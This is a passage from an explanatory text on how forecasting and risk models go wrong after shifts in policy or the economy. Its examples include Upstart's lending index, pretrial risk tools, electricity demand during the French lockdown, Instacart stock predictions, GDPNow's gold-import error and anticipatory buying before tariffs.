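In March 2023 Upstart began publishing the Upstart Macro Index, a monthly estimate of how much the economy was adding to its losses. Upstart's podcast, *Leaders in Lending*, explained that the index addresses how delinquency would change if a lender kept lending to the same group of people in different periods. Upstart uses a reference model to hold the mix of borrowers constant and attributes the remaining difference in defaults to the economy. A value of 1.25 means 25% more defaults than the long-run average. Upstart (2026) put the index at 1.53 on 3 November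 2026.

An index like this is a recalibration factor. A borrower whom the model rates at 2.9% in average conditions would be at about 4.4% when the index is 1.53. But the index treats everything outside the borrower mix as "macro", so a stimulus cheque and a fall in petrol prices affect it in the same way. It also absorbs any error the reference model makes in assessing borrowers. Published values can change too, as when Upstart revised the April figure from 1.46 to 1.43 in mid-2026.

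### The third quarter of 2025

Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the share of applications to Upstart that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. The company's models had reacted to macroeconomic signals, not to any single law or programme. The episode shows that when a model adjusts quickly to a changing default rate, a smaller share of applications may become loans.

According to Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company's index rose by almost 0.2 points during the quarter before subsiding, and borrowers were repaying loans faster, which leaves less interest to cover defaults. In response, the models approved fewer people, raised rates and sometimes offered smaller loans. Applications had grown by over 30%, to more than 2 million. At the earlier conversion rate, Upstart would have made nearly 500,000 loans that quarter instead of 428,000, though some of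 the gap came from new marketing that reached people less likely to qualify.

Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said that the model was "maybe overreacting" and that this was better than reacting too little. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, blamed part of the movement on sampling error and said that a new calibration method would halve it. Upstart had about 105,000 repayments falling due each day, or some 3 million a month. If 1% of them failed, chance alone would move the monthly failure rate by about half a percent of its value, or by 5 or 6% in a group a hundredth of that size. According to Upstart, the index had been between 1.4 and 1.5 for much of 2025, so a rise of almost 0.2 was a change of more than 10%. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation for errors in particular segments, but not for the overall rise.

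Sanjay Datta, the chief financial officer, put the index at about 1.2 or 1.3 for subprime borrowers and "quite a bit higher" for those with credit scores in the low to mid 700s. A single factor for all borrowers would have overcharged the subprime borrowers and undercharged the others.

Outsiders could confirm the result but not its cause. American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) reported loans of $2.9 billion, against the $3.3 billion analysts expected, and a 14.8% fall in the share price. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies called Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the rest of the market. Upstart said that its loans were performing well and that its models were separating good from bad borrowers better than ever. Good repayment doesn't rule out excessive caution, because the data don't include the people Upstart turned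 away.

### The argument about zombie predictions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home until trial. Under money bail, people who can't pay stay in jail. Many states have moved away from money bail in the past 15 years, and many of their courts now use a risk assessment, a simple model that adds up points for age, past convictions and missed court dates. The model sorts defendants into categories, each with a historical rate of missing court or being arrested again.

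In *Danger Ahead* (2018), Koepke and Robinson of the non-profit Upturn argued that pretrial risk assessment tools make "zombie predictions". Developers build the tools on old cases, which dated from 2006 and 2007 for Ohio's tool and originally from 1998 and 1999 for Virginia's. Koepke and Robinson argued that the reforms that introduce a tool usually bring other changes, some of which make defendants less likely to fail on pretrial release. Because the tool's data don't reflect these changes, it overestimates the risk. They argued that courts then put stricter conditions, such as curfews and regular check-ins, on people who don't need them. Studies have found that low-risk defendants do worse under such conditions, and the extra failures make the reform look like a mistake.

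Court reminders are the clearest example of a policy that changes the outcome. Many people miss court because they forget or can't leave work. In a New York City experiment, basic text-message reminders cut missed appearances by 21%, and more informative ones by 26%. In Jefferson County, Colorado, 92% of the defendants a caller reached came to court, compared with 73% of those the caller didn't reach. The New York result is stronger evidence because people who answer the phone probably differ from those who don't.

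The second mechanism is the effect of jail itself on reoffending. A study of Harris County, Texas, estimated that releasing 40,000 defendants who had received the lowest bail would have prevented about 1,600 felonies and 2,400 misdemeanours, because detention causes people to lose jobs and housing. A tool trained on people who spent two weeks in jail before release reflects the effects of that detention, which someone released the same day does not experience.

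Koepke and Robinson compared the forecasts of Colorado's tool, published in 2012, with what happened to released defendants in Denver and Mesa counties. The state passed its bail reform in May 2013. The 2014 figures, in percent:

| Risk category | Missed court: forecast | Denver | Mesa | New offence: forecast | Denver | Mesa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 20 | 7 | 21 |
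| 3 | 23 | 16 | 13 | 31 | 14 | 25 |
| 4 (highest) | 49 | 23 | 15 | 42 | 20 | 28 |

The tool ranked the categories correctly in every column but greatly overestimated the risk in the top category. For Denver's new offences, the pattern is close to pure label shift, with the actual odds at 30% to 42% of the forecast odds in all four categories. For missed court, people in the lowest category missed court as often as forecast or slightly more often, and the tool overestimated the risk only towards the top of the scale.

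Reminders might help high-risk defendants most, which would produce that pattern, but so would several things unrelated to reform. A tool's forecasts are often too extreme when it is used in a new place. Judges tend to keep the most worrying defendants in jail, so those released from the top category are safer than the category as a whole. In Denver, 20% of defendants were in that category when the designers had expected 8%, so the category can't have held the same sort of people there. The March 2018 draft of *Danger Ahead* said that zombie predictions "will" lead tools to overestimate risk, while the abstract of the published version says that they "may".

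### What later validation studies found

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed from about 750,000 cases, is the tool with the most follow-up research. It scores defendants from 1 to 6 on two scales, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity. Its ability to rank defendants by risk has stayed steady, though it was always modest. Severson and Ferguson, in *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (2024), examined 22,387 felony cases in New Mexico from 2017 to 2023 and found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69, depending on the outcome, similar to the first study there. APPR's *PSA Research*, a digest from an initiative that supports courts using the tool, reports AUCs between 0.61 and 0.68 for most scales in three other counties.

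These studies mostly don't address the problem Koepke and Robinson raised. AUC measures how well a tool ranks defendants by risk, not its calibration, so it would barely change if a reform halved every defendant's risk. A court that finds its tool "valid" by AUC therefore still doesn't know whether the tool is making zombie predictions.

The failure rate at each score is a better test. The table shows the percentage of released defendants whom police arrested or charged again, at the two ends of the new-criminal-activity scale. New Jersey cases are grouped by the year they began, and the state's reform took effect in January 2017.

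| Defendants | Score 1 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample used to build the PSA | 10 | 55 |
| New Jersey, 2017 | 9.7 | 61.6 |
| New Jersey, 2018 | 9 | 53 |
| New Jersey, 2021 | 11.6 | 58.2 |
| New Jersey, 2022 | 13.0 | 58.7 |
| New Jersey, 2023 | 10.9 | 66.2 |
| New Mexico | 8 | about 40 |

New Jersey's figures come from the New Jersey Judiciary's *2018 Report to the Governor and the Legislature*, its successors and APPR's digest, and New Mexico's come from *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. The places may count new offences differently, and New Jersey follows defendants for up to 22 months, so small gaps mean little. New Jersey's high scorers were not much safer than the old data suggested, and in most years they did worse. Only New Mexico shows the overestimate expected under the zombie argument, but on the failure-to-appear scale, 51.5% of its highest-risk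 defendants missed court, against 40% in the original sample.

New Jersey also compared defendants from 2014, under money bail, with those from 2017. The share charged with a new offence rose from 24.2% to 26.9%, and the court appearance rate fell from 92.7% to 89.4%. The Judiciary warned against reading much into such small changes, partly because people were harder to track in the 2014 data. Still, the figures don't support the large fall in risk that the argument needs.

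After Lucas County, Ohio, adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) and other changes in 2015, the missed-court rate fell from 30% to 24% and the new-arrest rate from 20% to 15%. The tool still ranked defendants about as well as it did elsewhere, but a model calibrated to the earlier years would have overstated the missed-court rate by a quarter. The county was also booking about 1,600 fewer people into jail each year, and more of them on serious charges, so the defendants before and after the changes were not the same mix. In Cook County, Illinois, the share of defendants released rose from 72% to 81%, and the rearrest rate stayed at about 17%.

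Koepke and Robinson also report that New Jersey's planners expected the new system to release 26.9% of defendants without conditions and detain 5.1%, but the 2017 figures were 7.5% and 18.1%. They said overestimated risk was one possible explanation, but they couldn't choose between it and others. The Judiciary's later report suggests a simpler explanation. Police sent 71% of defendants home with a summons in 2017, up from 54% in 2014, and these people never reached the hearing at which a judge uses the score. Those who did were probably a riskier group than the planners had expected, which would be covariate shift. Sacramento County Probation (2022) describes a similar effect in California, where an emergency rule in 2020 set bail at $0 for many charges and people went home without an assessment.

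The pandemic then changed both outcomes in New Jersey. Courts moved hearings online, and the appearance rate rose from around 90% to over 97% in 2020, partly because people could attend by phone. A tool trained on in-person hearings would have overestimated the risk of missed hearings, a problem Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions". Courts also suspended jury trials, so defendants waited longer and had more time to be arrested. The share charged with a serious new offence rose from 13.7% for 2017 to 20.3% for 2020, and the New Jersey Judiciary says that longer waits contributed. New expungement laws also account for some of the rise, because they deleted many minor cases from the data, and the people in those cases were generally at lower risk of rearrest.

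## Lockdowns and demand forecasts

The pandemic emptied offices, shops and factories, and companies that forecast demand found out within days that their forecasts were off. They could see this quickly because their label delay, the time between a prediction and the moment its outcome is known, is short. A lender may wait two years to learn whether a loan defaults, while a power company can measure today's electricity use by tomorrow. This makes demand forecasting a good field for comparing ways to repair a model after a sudden change. It is harder to tell how much of the change the rules caused, because stay-at-home orders arrived at the same time as the fear of infection.

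### What goes into a load forecast

Grid operators have to match supply to demand from moment to moment and can store only a little electricity, so they plan a day ahead which power stations to run. They base the plan on a forecast of load, the industry's word for electricity demand. Most forecasts combine the calendar, the weather and recent load. A simplified version of a model for French demand is

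load = a(day) + b(day) · yesterday's load + c · last week's load + f(temperature) + g(time of year)

Here a and b each take a different value for each day of the week, and f and g are smooth curves fitted to past data. Statisticians call this a generalised additive model because the forecast is a sum of separate effects. The French forecasters fit a separate model for each half-hour of the day.

Ghanavati and Mosallaei (2026), in *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England*, measured how much each kind of input contributes to a forecast. Demand in New England averages about 325,000 megawatt-hours a day. In their best model, the previous day's demand moved the forecast by 8,470 megawatt-hours on average, the day of the week by 5,871, and the average temperature in Portland, Maine, by 2,343. When they removed all past demand from the inputs, the typical error rose by 36%, but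 weather and the calendar still explained 86% of the variation in demand.

A stay-at-home order changes the weekly pattern of electricity demand without changing the weather. Suppose load at 8 a.m. is normally 50 gigawatts on a Sunday and 60 on a Monday, and a simple model forecasts Monday's load as 1.2 times Sunday's. During a lockdown, Sunday's load is 46 and Monday's is only 48 because offices stay shut. The model forecasts 55.2 for Monday, which is 15% too high. If Saturday's load is normally 0.9 times Friday's, and lockdown brings Friday down to 48 and Saturday to 47, the same method forecasts 43.2 for Saturday, which is 8% too low.

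So yesterday's load does reflect the lockdown, but the model combines it with a weekly pattern that no longer holds. This is concept shift, as it was for the courier when the city cut the speed limit.

### The French lockdown

A team of researchers tested this on French national demand. They date the lockdown from 16 March 2020. Their ordinary additive model had an average error of 1.39% over the six and a half months before that date and 4.83% in the month after it. In both cases the figure is the average gap between forecast and actual load, as a percentage of actual load. Almost all their models forecast too much at first. The team then compared several remedies (errors in percent):

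| Method | 1 Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, unchanged | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter, no break date | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter with break date | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuning on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Coefficient changes from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Changes from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
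| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted mixture without the Saturday model | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Weighted mixture with the Saturday model | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

A Kalman filter is a method for updating an estimate as new measurements arrive. Here it updates the weights on the parts of the additive model. For a single weight θ on an input scaled to 1, the update is

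new θ = old θ + K · (actual − forecast), with K = P / (P + σ²)

where P is the current uncertainty about θ and σ² is the ordinary random variation in load. After years of stable data P is small. If it is 1% of σ², K is about 0.01, and the weight moves by only a hundredth of each miss. That is sensible in normal times and much too slow in a lockdown. The researchers therefore raised P on the day the lockdown began. If P jumps to equal σ², K becomes 0.5, and the weight moves by half of the next miss.

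Adding the date of the change, 16 March, reduced the first-month error from 3.66% to 2.73% for the version of the filter that lets its weights drift, and from 4.81% to 2.79% for the version that assumes constant weights. The date was public and was the only information added. The researchers did not have to specify the size or direction of the change.

Fine-tuning starts from the old coefficients and adjusts them in a limited number of small steps that each reduce the error on recent data. Stopping early keeps the model close to what it had learned from years of normal demand, so a few weeks of lockdown data are enough. Fine-tuning scored 2.78%, about the same as the filter. It mainly changed the coefficients on past load, with the one for Mondays falling most and the one for Saturdays rising, as in the example above. The temperature curve hardly moved, which suggests that the relationship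 between cold and demand survived the lockdown. This isn't proof, because this kind of adjustment can favour coefficients on large inputs, such as yesterday's load.

Both methods need French lockdown data, and there was none on the first morning. Italy had locked down a week earlier, on 9 March, so the team built a similar model for Italy, fine-tuned it on Italian data from 28 February onwards, and recorded how much each coefficient changed. They scaled these changes by the ratio of French to Italian consumption and added them to the French coefficients, leaving out the time-of-year effect because it differs too much between countries. Over the first two days, the typical error of this model was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the unchanged model and 2,674 for the Kalman filter with the break date.

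The advantage disappeared in the second month, when Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. The borrowed changes then made the forecasts worse than no correction, with an error of 6.09% against 3.12%. Fine-tuning the borrowed model on French data as it came in reduced the error to 1.72%.

A weighted mixture of all the forecasts did best in the first month. It gives more weight to models that have recently done well. The researchers included the ordinary model run as if every day were a Saturday, because daily load curves had come to look like Saturday's. By itself, this Saturday model was the worst in the first month, with an error of 6.09%. Adding it still reduced the mixture's error from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its forecasts were too low while the other models' were too high. For example, if the others are 5% too high and the Saturday model is 6% too low, giving the Saturday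 model a weight of 45% almost cancels the errors. By the second period the other models had adapted, and including the Saturday model made the mixture slightly worse.

The Saturday model benefited partly from hindsight, because the team had already seen lockdown data when they thought of it. An operator could have noticed that lockdown days resembled Saturdays within a week or so, but probably not on the first day. Even the best mixture had twice as large an error in the first month of lockdown as it had before.

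### Adding the disruption as an input

Another remedy is to give the model a measure of the disruption, as the courier could have done with the speed limit. Ghanavati and Mosallaei tried this with eight inputs based on case and death counts. They trained on data up to March 2022 and tested on data from August 2022 to February 2023. Removing the pandemic inputs reduced the typical error by 0.8% to 1.7% in three of four models and raised it by 3.2% in the other. They conclude that the models had learned pandemic patterns that no longer applied.

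The differences are too small to prove much. Retraining one of these models with nothing changed moved its error by almost 5%. The best model gave the same result when retrained, but its average percentage error got slightly worse without the pandemic inputs. The safer conclusion is that the case counts didn't help, which is plausible because a thousand new cases meant closed offices in 2020 and very little in late 2022.

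For forecasting demand, measuring what people do has worked better than measuring the disease. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) examines France from September 2022 to March 2023, when the country was saving electricity and demand fell much as it had in the first lockdown, but for more than six months. Additive models again forecast poorly, although nobody had to stay at home. Adding mobile phone data, including an index of how many people were at work, improved the best existing forecasts by about 10%. The link between the number of people at work and load probably holds whether people stay away because of a lockdown order, illness or the cost of heating.

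### Empty shelves

Grocery sales changed even faster than electricity demand. Shoppers for the American company Instacart collect groceries from ordinary stores and deliver them. The company can't see the shelves, so a model predicts whether a shopper will find each item. Vanian (2020) reported in the Fortune article *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the company's metric for these predictions fell from 93% to 61%, starting in mid-March. Customers who normally bought toilet paper only occasionally were suddenly clearing the shelves of it, along with wipes, eggs and cheese.

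Instacart had been training the model on several weeks of shoppers' reports and cut this to at most ten days, so that data from before a sudden change would drop out sooner. Five days after such a change, 82% of a four-week training set still dates from before it, compared with half of a ten-day set. After ten days, the four-week set is still 64% old data, while the ten-day set has none. The shorter window gives a smaller sample, which matters most for items that few people buy. The company also started updating its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the metric had recovered to about 85%.

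Retraining takes time, so Instacart also changed how it used its predictions. It explains in *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* that it offers an item for sale when the predicted chance of finding it is above a threshold. A higher threshold disappoints fewer customers but hides some items that are in stock. Staff can change the threshold without retraining the model, and can set it separately for each retailer, location and product category. Panic buying emptied some shelves and left others full, so a single threshold would have hidden items that were easy to find.

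According to the US energy statistics agency, the EIA, California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March. The model's accuracy was already falling by then, so such orders did not start this shift. Some people may have stocked up because they expected an order, which would be an anticipation effect, but many were afraid of running out. Stores then set their own limits on how many of an item each customer could buy. Instacart built a tool to show these limits in its apps, and the limits eventually covered more than 350 retail partners and over 25,000 stores.

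### Pretrained forecasters

All these remedies adjust a model fitted to one company's or one country's data. Since about 2023 developers have offered an alternative, the time-series foundation model. They train it on a large collection of series from many fields, and a user can give it the recent history of a new series and get a forecast without any fitting. In principle such a model could forecast better during a lockdown, because its training data contain many sudden drops and recoveries from elsewhere.

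Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested how well Amazon's Chronos, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT forecast New Zealand's economic growth one quarter ahead. From 2020 to 2022, repeating the last known growth rate gave an average error of 6.4 percentage points for the whole economy, compared with 5.6 for TimeGPT and 2.5 for the largest Moirai model. That Moirai model's error was still about seventeen times its 2017 to 2019 error of 0.15 points. The pretrained models' forecasts stayed biased for several quarters after the shock, and in 2023 and 2024 TimeGPT's error was almost three times that of repeating the last figure.

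The test covers quarterly growth and only 12 pandemic quarters, so it provides little evidence about hourly load. The researchers also acknowledge that the models came out after the pandemic and that their training data may have included the series they had to forecast. If so, the test doesn't show how well the models would forecast through an unforeseen shock.

*t0* (2026) reports that a popular training collection contains the electricity demand of Victoria, Australia, twice, and that a common test also uses Victoria's demand. When the test was repeated on data from 2024, which the collection can't contain, every model's error was 2 to 2.6 times as large as on the original test period in 2014. Demand in 2024 may also have been harder to forecast, so memorisation of the 2014 data may not explain the whole gap.

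*Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found average errors of 7.7% to more than 14% for models used without tuning, and judged these errors too high for running a grid. Those figures include solar and wind power, which are harder to forecast than load. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes forecasts made from past load alone from forecasts that also use weather and calendar information. A model that uses only past load can't react to a lockdown until load has fallen, however well it was trained. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (2026) argues for testing forecasters on specific kinds of disruption, and a lockdown would be an obvious one to include.

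### Orders and fear

Governments issued stay-at-home orders in response to a virus that people already feared, and many would have stayed at home without the orders. Researchers usually separate the effect of the orders from the effect of fear by comparing places with similar outbreaks and different rules.

Denmark shut down much of its economy in March 2020 and Sweden did not. Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues (2020) used transactions from a large Scandinavian bank and found that spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and by a further 4 percentage points in Denmark. On these figures, the shutdown accounts for about a seventh of the Danish fall. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, compared similar American businesses in the same commuting area, some under a shutdown order and some just outside its boundary. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, of which legal restrictions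 explain only 7. Visits began to drop before the orders and fell further where more people had died of COVID-19.

Bütler (2022), in *Economics and economists during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reports published estimates that 50% to 90% of the downturn came from voluntary changes in behavior. In Switzerland, an index of people's movements had already fallen to 40% of its normal level when the government declared a shutdown. In the German data in *Inferring Mobility Reductions from COVID-19 Disease Spread along the Urban-Rural Gradient* (2025), time spent out of the home also often changed before the rules did.

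A fall that came before a lockdown order wasn't necessarily voluntary. People may stay at home because they expect an order next week, and milder rules, such as school closures, often came before the strict ones. Comparisons between neighbouring counties can also miss part of the effect, since an order in one county may frighten people in the next. The share of the fall due to rules could therefore be somewhat larger than a seventh or an eighth, but these problems would have to be very large to reverse the result for shopping.

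For electricity, the rules seem to have mattered more than voluntary caution. In *The Effect of Social Distancing Mandates on Small Commercial Electricity Users*, Amer, Melino and Siow (2020) studied small businesses in Ontario, whose consumption by mid-April 2020 was about 20% below that of the previous two years. The province imposed nearly the same rules everywhere, but infections differed greatly between districts. The economists measured voluntary caution by how much consumption changed with each day's local case reports while the rules stayed the same. In every district, the rules explained more of the predicted decline than local infections did.

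This method probably overstates the effect of the rules. Most of them came between 13 and 18 March, so the method attributes to them anything else that changed across the whole province that week, such as Ontarians closing their businesses because of the news from Italy. The study accounts only for caution that depended on local cases.

International comparisons point the same way and have a similar weakness. In *Global changes in electricity consumption during COVID-19*, Buechler, Powell and colleagues (2021) estimated that consumption in April 2020 was on average 7.6% lower across 53 countries and regions than it would have been without the pandemic. Each extra point on an index of government strictness, which runs up to 100, was associated with a further fall of 0.065 percentage points, so an 80-point rise was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points. That estimate holds shopping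 trips and deaths constant, so it excludes any effect the rules had by keeping people out of shops. But governments also tightened rules when people were most worried, which would make the rules' effect look larger than it was.

*Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* identifies Sweden as the exception among the European countries it compares, with the lightest restrictions and no substantial fall in electricity demand. But Buechler and colleagues also found little change in Denmark, which did shut down, so Sweden's result alone can't show that restrictions caused the falls elsewhere.

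The results for shopping and electricity may differ because a frightened customer stops visiting a shop, but the shop's lights and refrigerators stay on until the owner closes it, which an order can force. In the United States, school closures and limits on businesses raised household electricity use by 4% to 5% and cut commercial use by 5% to 8%. These changes partly offset each other, so total load changed less than either. Buechler and colleagues also found that countries where demand normally dropped most on public holidays tended to see the largest falls in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.60. Holiday demand had already given forecasters a rough measure of how closing workplaces affects load, which is also why the French Saturday model was useful.

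Goolsbee and Syverson found that lockdown orders had little effect on overall consumer visits but moved a significant amount of activity from restaurants and bars to grocers and other food sellers. A grocer's demand forecasts could therefore be badly wrong even when total consumer traffic barely changed.

The share of the decline due to rules also affects what a forecaster should expect when a rule ends. When American states repealed their shutdown orders, visits rose only slightly, by about as much as the orders had reduced them. A forecaster who assumed that repeal restored the old relationship would have ordered too much stock, because many customers were still staying home. The French filter would have avoided this error because it used the date only as a signal to learn faster.

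## Announced tariffs and taxes: buying before the date

A tax that people know is coming changes demand before it takes effect. Someone who expects a higher price in April can buy in March instead. This change in behaviour between the announcement date and the effective date is called an anticipation effect, and an opposite change often follows it.

### Thirty washing machines

Suppose a shop sells 100 washing machines a month. In February the government announces a tax that will start on 1 April, and 30 customers who would have bought in April buy in March instead. A simple model forecasts each month's sales by repeating the previous month's figure.

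| Month | Sales | Forecast | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| March | 130 | 100 | +30 |
| April | 70 | 130 | −60 |
| May | 100 | 70 | +30 |

The shop runs short in March and overstocks in April. Total sales over the three months are still 300, and the three forecast errors add up to zero, so a manager who checks only the quarter's average error will find nothing wrong.

Adapting quickly to new data increases forecast error when people buy ahead of a tariff or tax. A model that always forecast 100 would miss by 30 in both March and April, while a model that follows the latest figure would miss by 60 in April. During the lockdowns, forecasters did better by giving more weight to recent data, because the change lasted for weeks or months. Sales that rise before a tariff or tax fall after it takes effect, so the most recent month is a poor guide to the next.

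The error can also come back a year later. Many retailers forecast from the same month of the previous year, so they would predict 130 for the next March and 70 for the next April when the true figure is 100 for both.

Buying before the date also distorts estimates of how customers respond to prices. If the tax adds 5% to the price, a model fitted to March and April, when sales fall by 46%, would estimate that each 1% increase in price reduces sales by about 9%. In the example, the tax has no lasting effect on sales. If it had also permanently put off five customers a month, sales would have been 130, 65 and 95 in March, April and May, and the shop could not have told the two cases apart with any confidence until May.

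How much buying shifts ahead of a tariff depends on the cost of buying early. If a 10% tariff is certain and holding stock costs 1.5% of its value a month, an importer gains by buying up to six months ahead, unless the goods are perishable, like lettuce. If the importer sees only a one-in-five chance of the tariff, the expected saving is 2%, which pays for little more than a month of storage. For goods that cost almost nothing to move and keep, even a small chance of a tariff is enough to justify buying early.

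### Gold and GDPNow

An investor with gold bars in a London vault can move them to New York for little more than the cost of transport and recasting. Many owners did this in late 2024 and early 2025, because tariffs might make gold already in the United States worth more than gold that still had to enter. Monthly US gold imports are typically $1 billion to $4 billion, but they averaged $29.1 billion in January and February 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (Pendered, *GDPNow*).

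The bank runs GDPNow, a statistical model that estimates how fast the American economy is growing before the official figure comes out. Economists call such an estimate a nowcast. GDP, the value of what a country produces, is the sum

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

where investment includes the change in firms' inventories. The formula subtracts imports only because the other terms already include foreign goods. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that calculates GDP, gives an example in which imports rise by $500 and all of the goods go into inventories. Inventories rise by $500, imports take $500 away, and GDP stays the same, as BEA explains.

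Gold moved from one vault to another does not add to consumption or inventories as GDP measures them. Official GDP therefore largely excludes such movements and treats them as transfers of financial assets, according to a note by bank economists on FXStreet (2025). GDPNow did not exclude them, so it subtracted the gold like any other import without adding an offsetting amount elsewhere.

The nowcasts below are for GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, in percent at an annual rate. They come from the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2025) and from *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter* (2025) by Patrick Higgins, the economist who developed the model.

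| Date | Standard model | Gold-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | +2.3 | – |
| 28 February | −1.5 | – |
| 3 March | −2.8 | – |
| 28 March | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| 1 April | −3.7 | −1.4 |
| 24 April | −2.5 | −0.4 |
| 29 April (final) | −2.7 | −1.5 |
| Official first estimate | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Trade data caused most of the first fall. On 28 February the model's estimate of net exports' contribution to growth went from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points, which accounts for 3.3 points of a 3.8-point drop (Calculated Risk, 2025). Gold accounted for 60% of the January widening in the goods trade deficit. The next fall, to −2.8%, came from consumer spending and investment rather than gold. *Nowcast For US Q1 GDP Falls Sharply* (2025) quotes the bank's explanation that new data had cut estimated growth in consumer spending from 1.3% to zero and in private fixed investment from 3.5% to 0.1%.

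Nobody could simply remove the gold from the import figures on 28 February, because the official data did not yet list it separately. Customs officials record gold bars under "finished metal shapes", and imports under the relevant code rose from $2.08 billion in November 2024 to $28.69 billion in January 2025. The advance trade report includes these imports in industrial supplies and materials, a broad category that it doesn't break down. BEA's series for nonmonetary gold, meaning gold outside official reserves, includes the metal shapes it reclassifies, but that series came out only with the full trade report on 6 March.

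The surge in gold shipments showed up earlier in Swiss data, which often appear a week or more before the American advance report. Swiss gold exports to the United States jumped to $17.2 billion in January, from under $400 million in each of the first two months of 2024. The Atlanta Fed decided against using the Swiss figures because they don't come from a US government source. The adjusted model instead leaves out the advance report's industrial-supplies figure, which avoids the error but also excludes a lot of genuine trade.

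Analysts who knew about the gold could adjust for it by hand. On 28 February, Goldman Sachs lowered its estimate by only 0.4 points, to +1.4%, and warned that gold made the quarter look weaker than it was. Its estimate was still 1.7 points above the first official figure, while GDPNow's −1.5% that day was 1.2 points below that figure. A forecaster who dismissed the whole fall in GDPNow as a gold problem would therefore have overestimated growth.

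### Why fixing the gold was not enough

On 6 March, Higgins added a second version of the model that removes gold from exports and imports. The bank published both versions until the end of April. It had changed the model's code mid-quarter only once before, during the pandemic.

The Atlanta Fed calculated that if gold imports had stayed at $29.1 billion in March, they would have been $22.2 billion a month above the previous quarter's average, or about $266 billion a year. Removing them would then have raised the growth estimate by 3.6 percentage points. The estimates with and without gold differed by a little more than half of that in April, because the model was already forecasting lower gold imports in March and gives monthly trade data only partial weight.

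The adjustment halved the final error, from 2.4 points to 1.2. That was still almost twice the average error of GDPNow's final forecasts since 2021, which was 0.65 points.

The largest remaining error was in inventories. Companies had also hurried to import ordinary goods, and wholesalers' stocks of medicines in particular grew. Real goods imports rose at an annual rate of 50.9%, the fastest since 1972 apart from the rebound in the third quarter of 2020, and took 4.79 points off growth. In principle these goods should have added about as much to GDP through inventories or spending as they subtracted through imports. But GDPNow estimates 13 components of GDP from separate data, and the monthly inventory figures didn't show all the goods arriving. Both versions of the model estimated that inventories contributed 0.30 points to growth, while BEA's estimate was 2.25.

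Part of that gap arose because BEA's statisticians adjusted the March inventory figures "to account for a notable increase in imports". The GDP release did not give the size of the adjustment, but Higgins found that putting BEA's March figures for wholesalers into the model would have raised its estimate by 0.84 points, and an estimate cited in the *Wall Street Journal* put the effect on growth at 1.2 points. So roughly half of the inventory error came from a human judgement that the model had no data on. A model can learn how official statistics usually follow from monthly surveys, but that relationship changes when statisticians react to a tariff.

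Correcting inventories alone wouldn't have been enough either. With BEA's 2.25 points for inventories in place of its own 0.30, the gold-adjusted model would have forecast about +0.45%, 0.75 points too high. Its other errors had partly offset the inventory error. Tariffs had moved imports, inventories and spending together, but the model's components had learned their relationships from quarters in which nobody was rushing to buy before a deadline.

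A cruder check gave a warning before the official figure came out. Since 1972, growth in the production of goods has tended to follow growth in manufacturing output, with a correlation of 0.76. The Atlanta Fed compared its nowcasts with this relationship. The standard model's result lay well outside the range containing 95% of past quarters, and the adjusted model's lay just inside the lower edge. The test requires no knowledge of gold, tariffs or customs codes, so it is useful before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

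### The reversal in the second quarter

As in the washing-machine example, the movement then reversed. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) reports that GDP grew 3.8% in the second quarter, mainly because imports fell, after a revised −0.6% in the first. The average of the two, 1.6%, describes the economy in early 2025 much better than either figure alone.

The Atlanta Fed had allowed for this by making the gold-adjusted version its standard model on 30 April, partly because falling gold imports would have made the old version overstate second-quarter growth. In early May the old version was already forecasting stronger growth than the new one. If the bank had instead corrected the old model by adding its recent average error, the second-quarter forecast would have moved further in the wrong direction.

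A similar movement occurred in January 2026, when GDPNow's estimate jumped. The data vendor CEIC attributed the jump to falling imports of medicines and gold. But the model had excluded gold for nine months by then, so medicines and other ordinary imports are the more likely cause.

### A tax credit with an end date

The end of the American tax credit for electric cars is a clearer example of a deadline, because buyers knew what they would lose and when. The credit was worth up to $7,500 on a new car. A law signed on 4 July 2025 ended it for cars bought after 30 September, which gave buyers almost three months to act.

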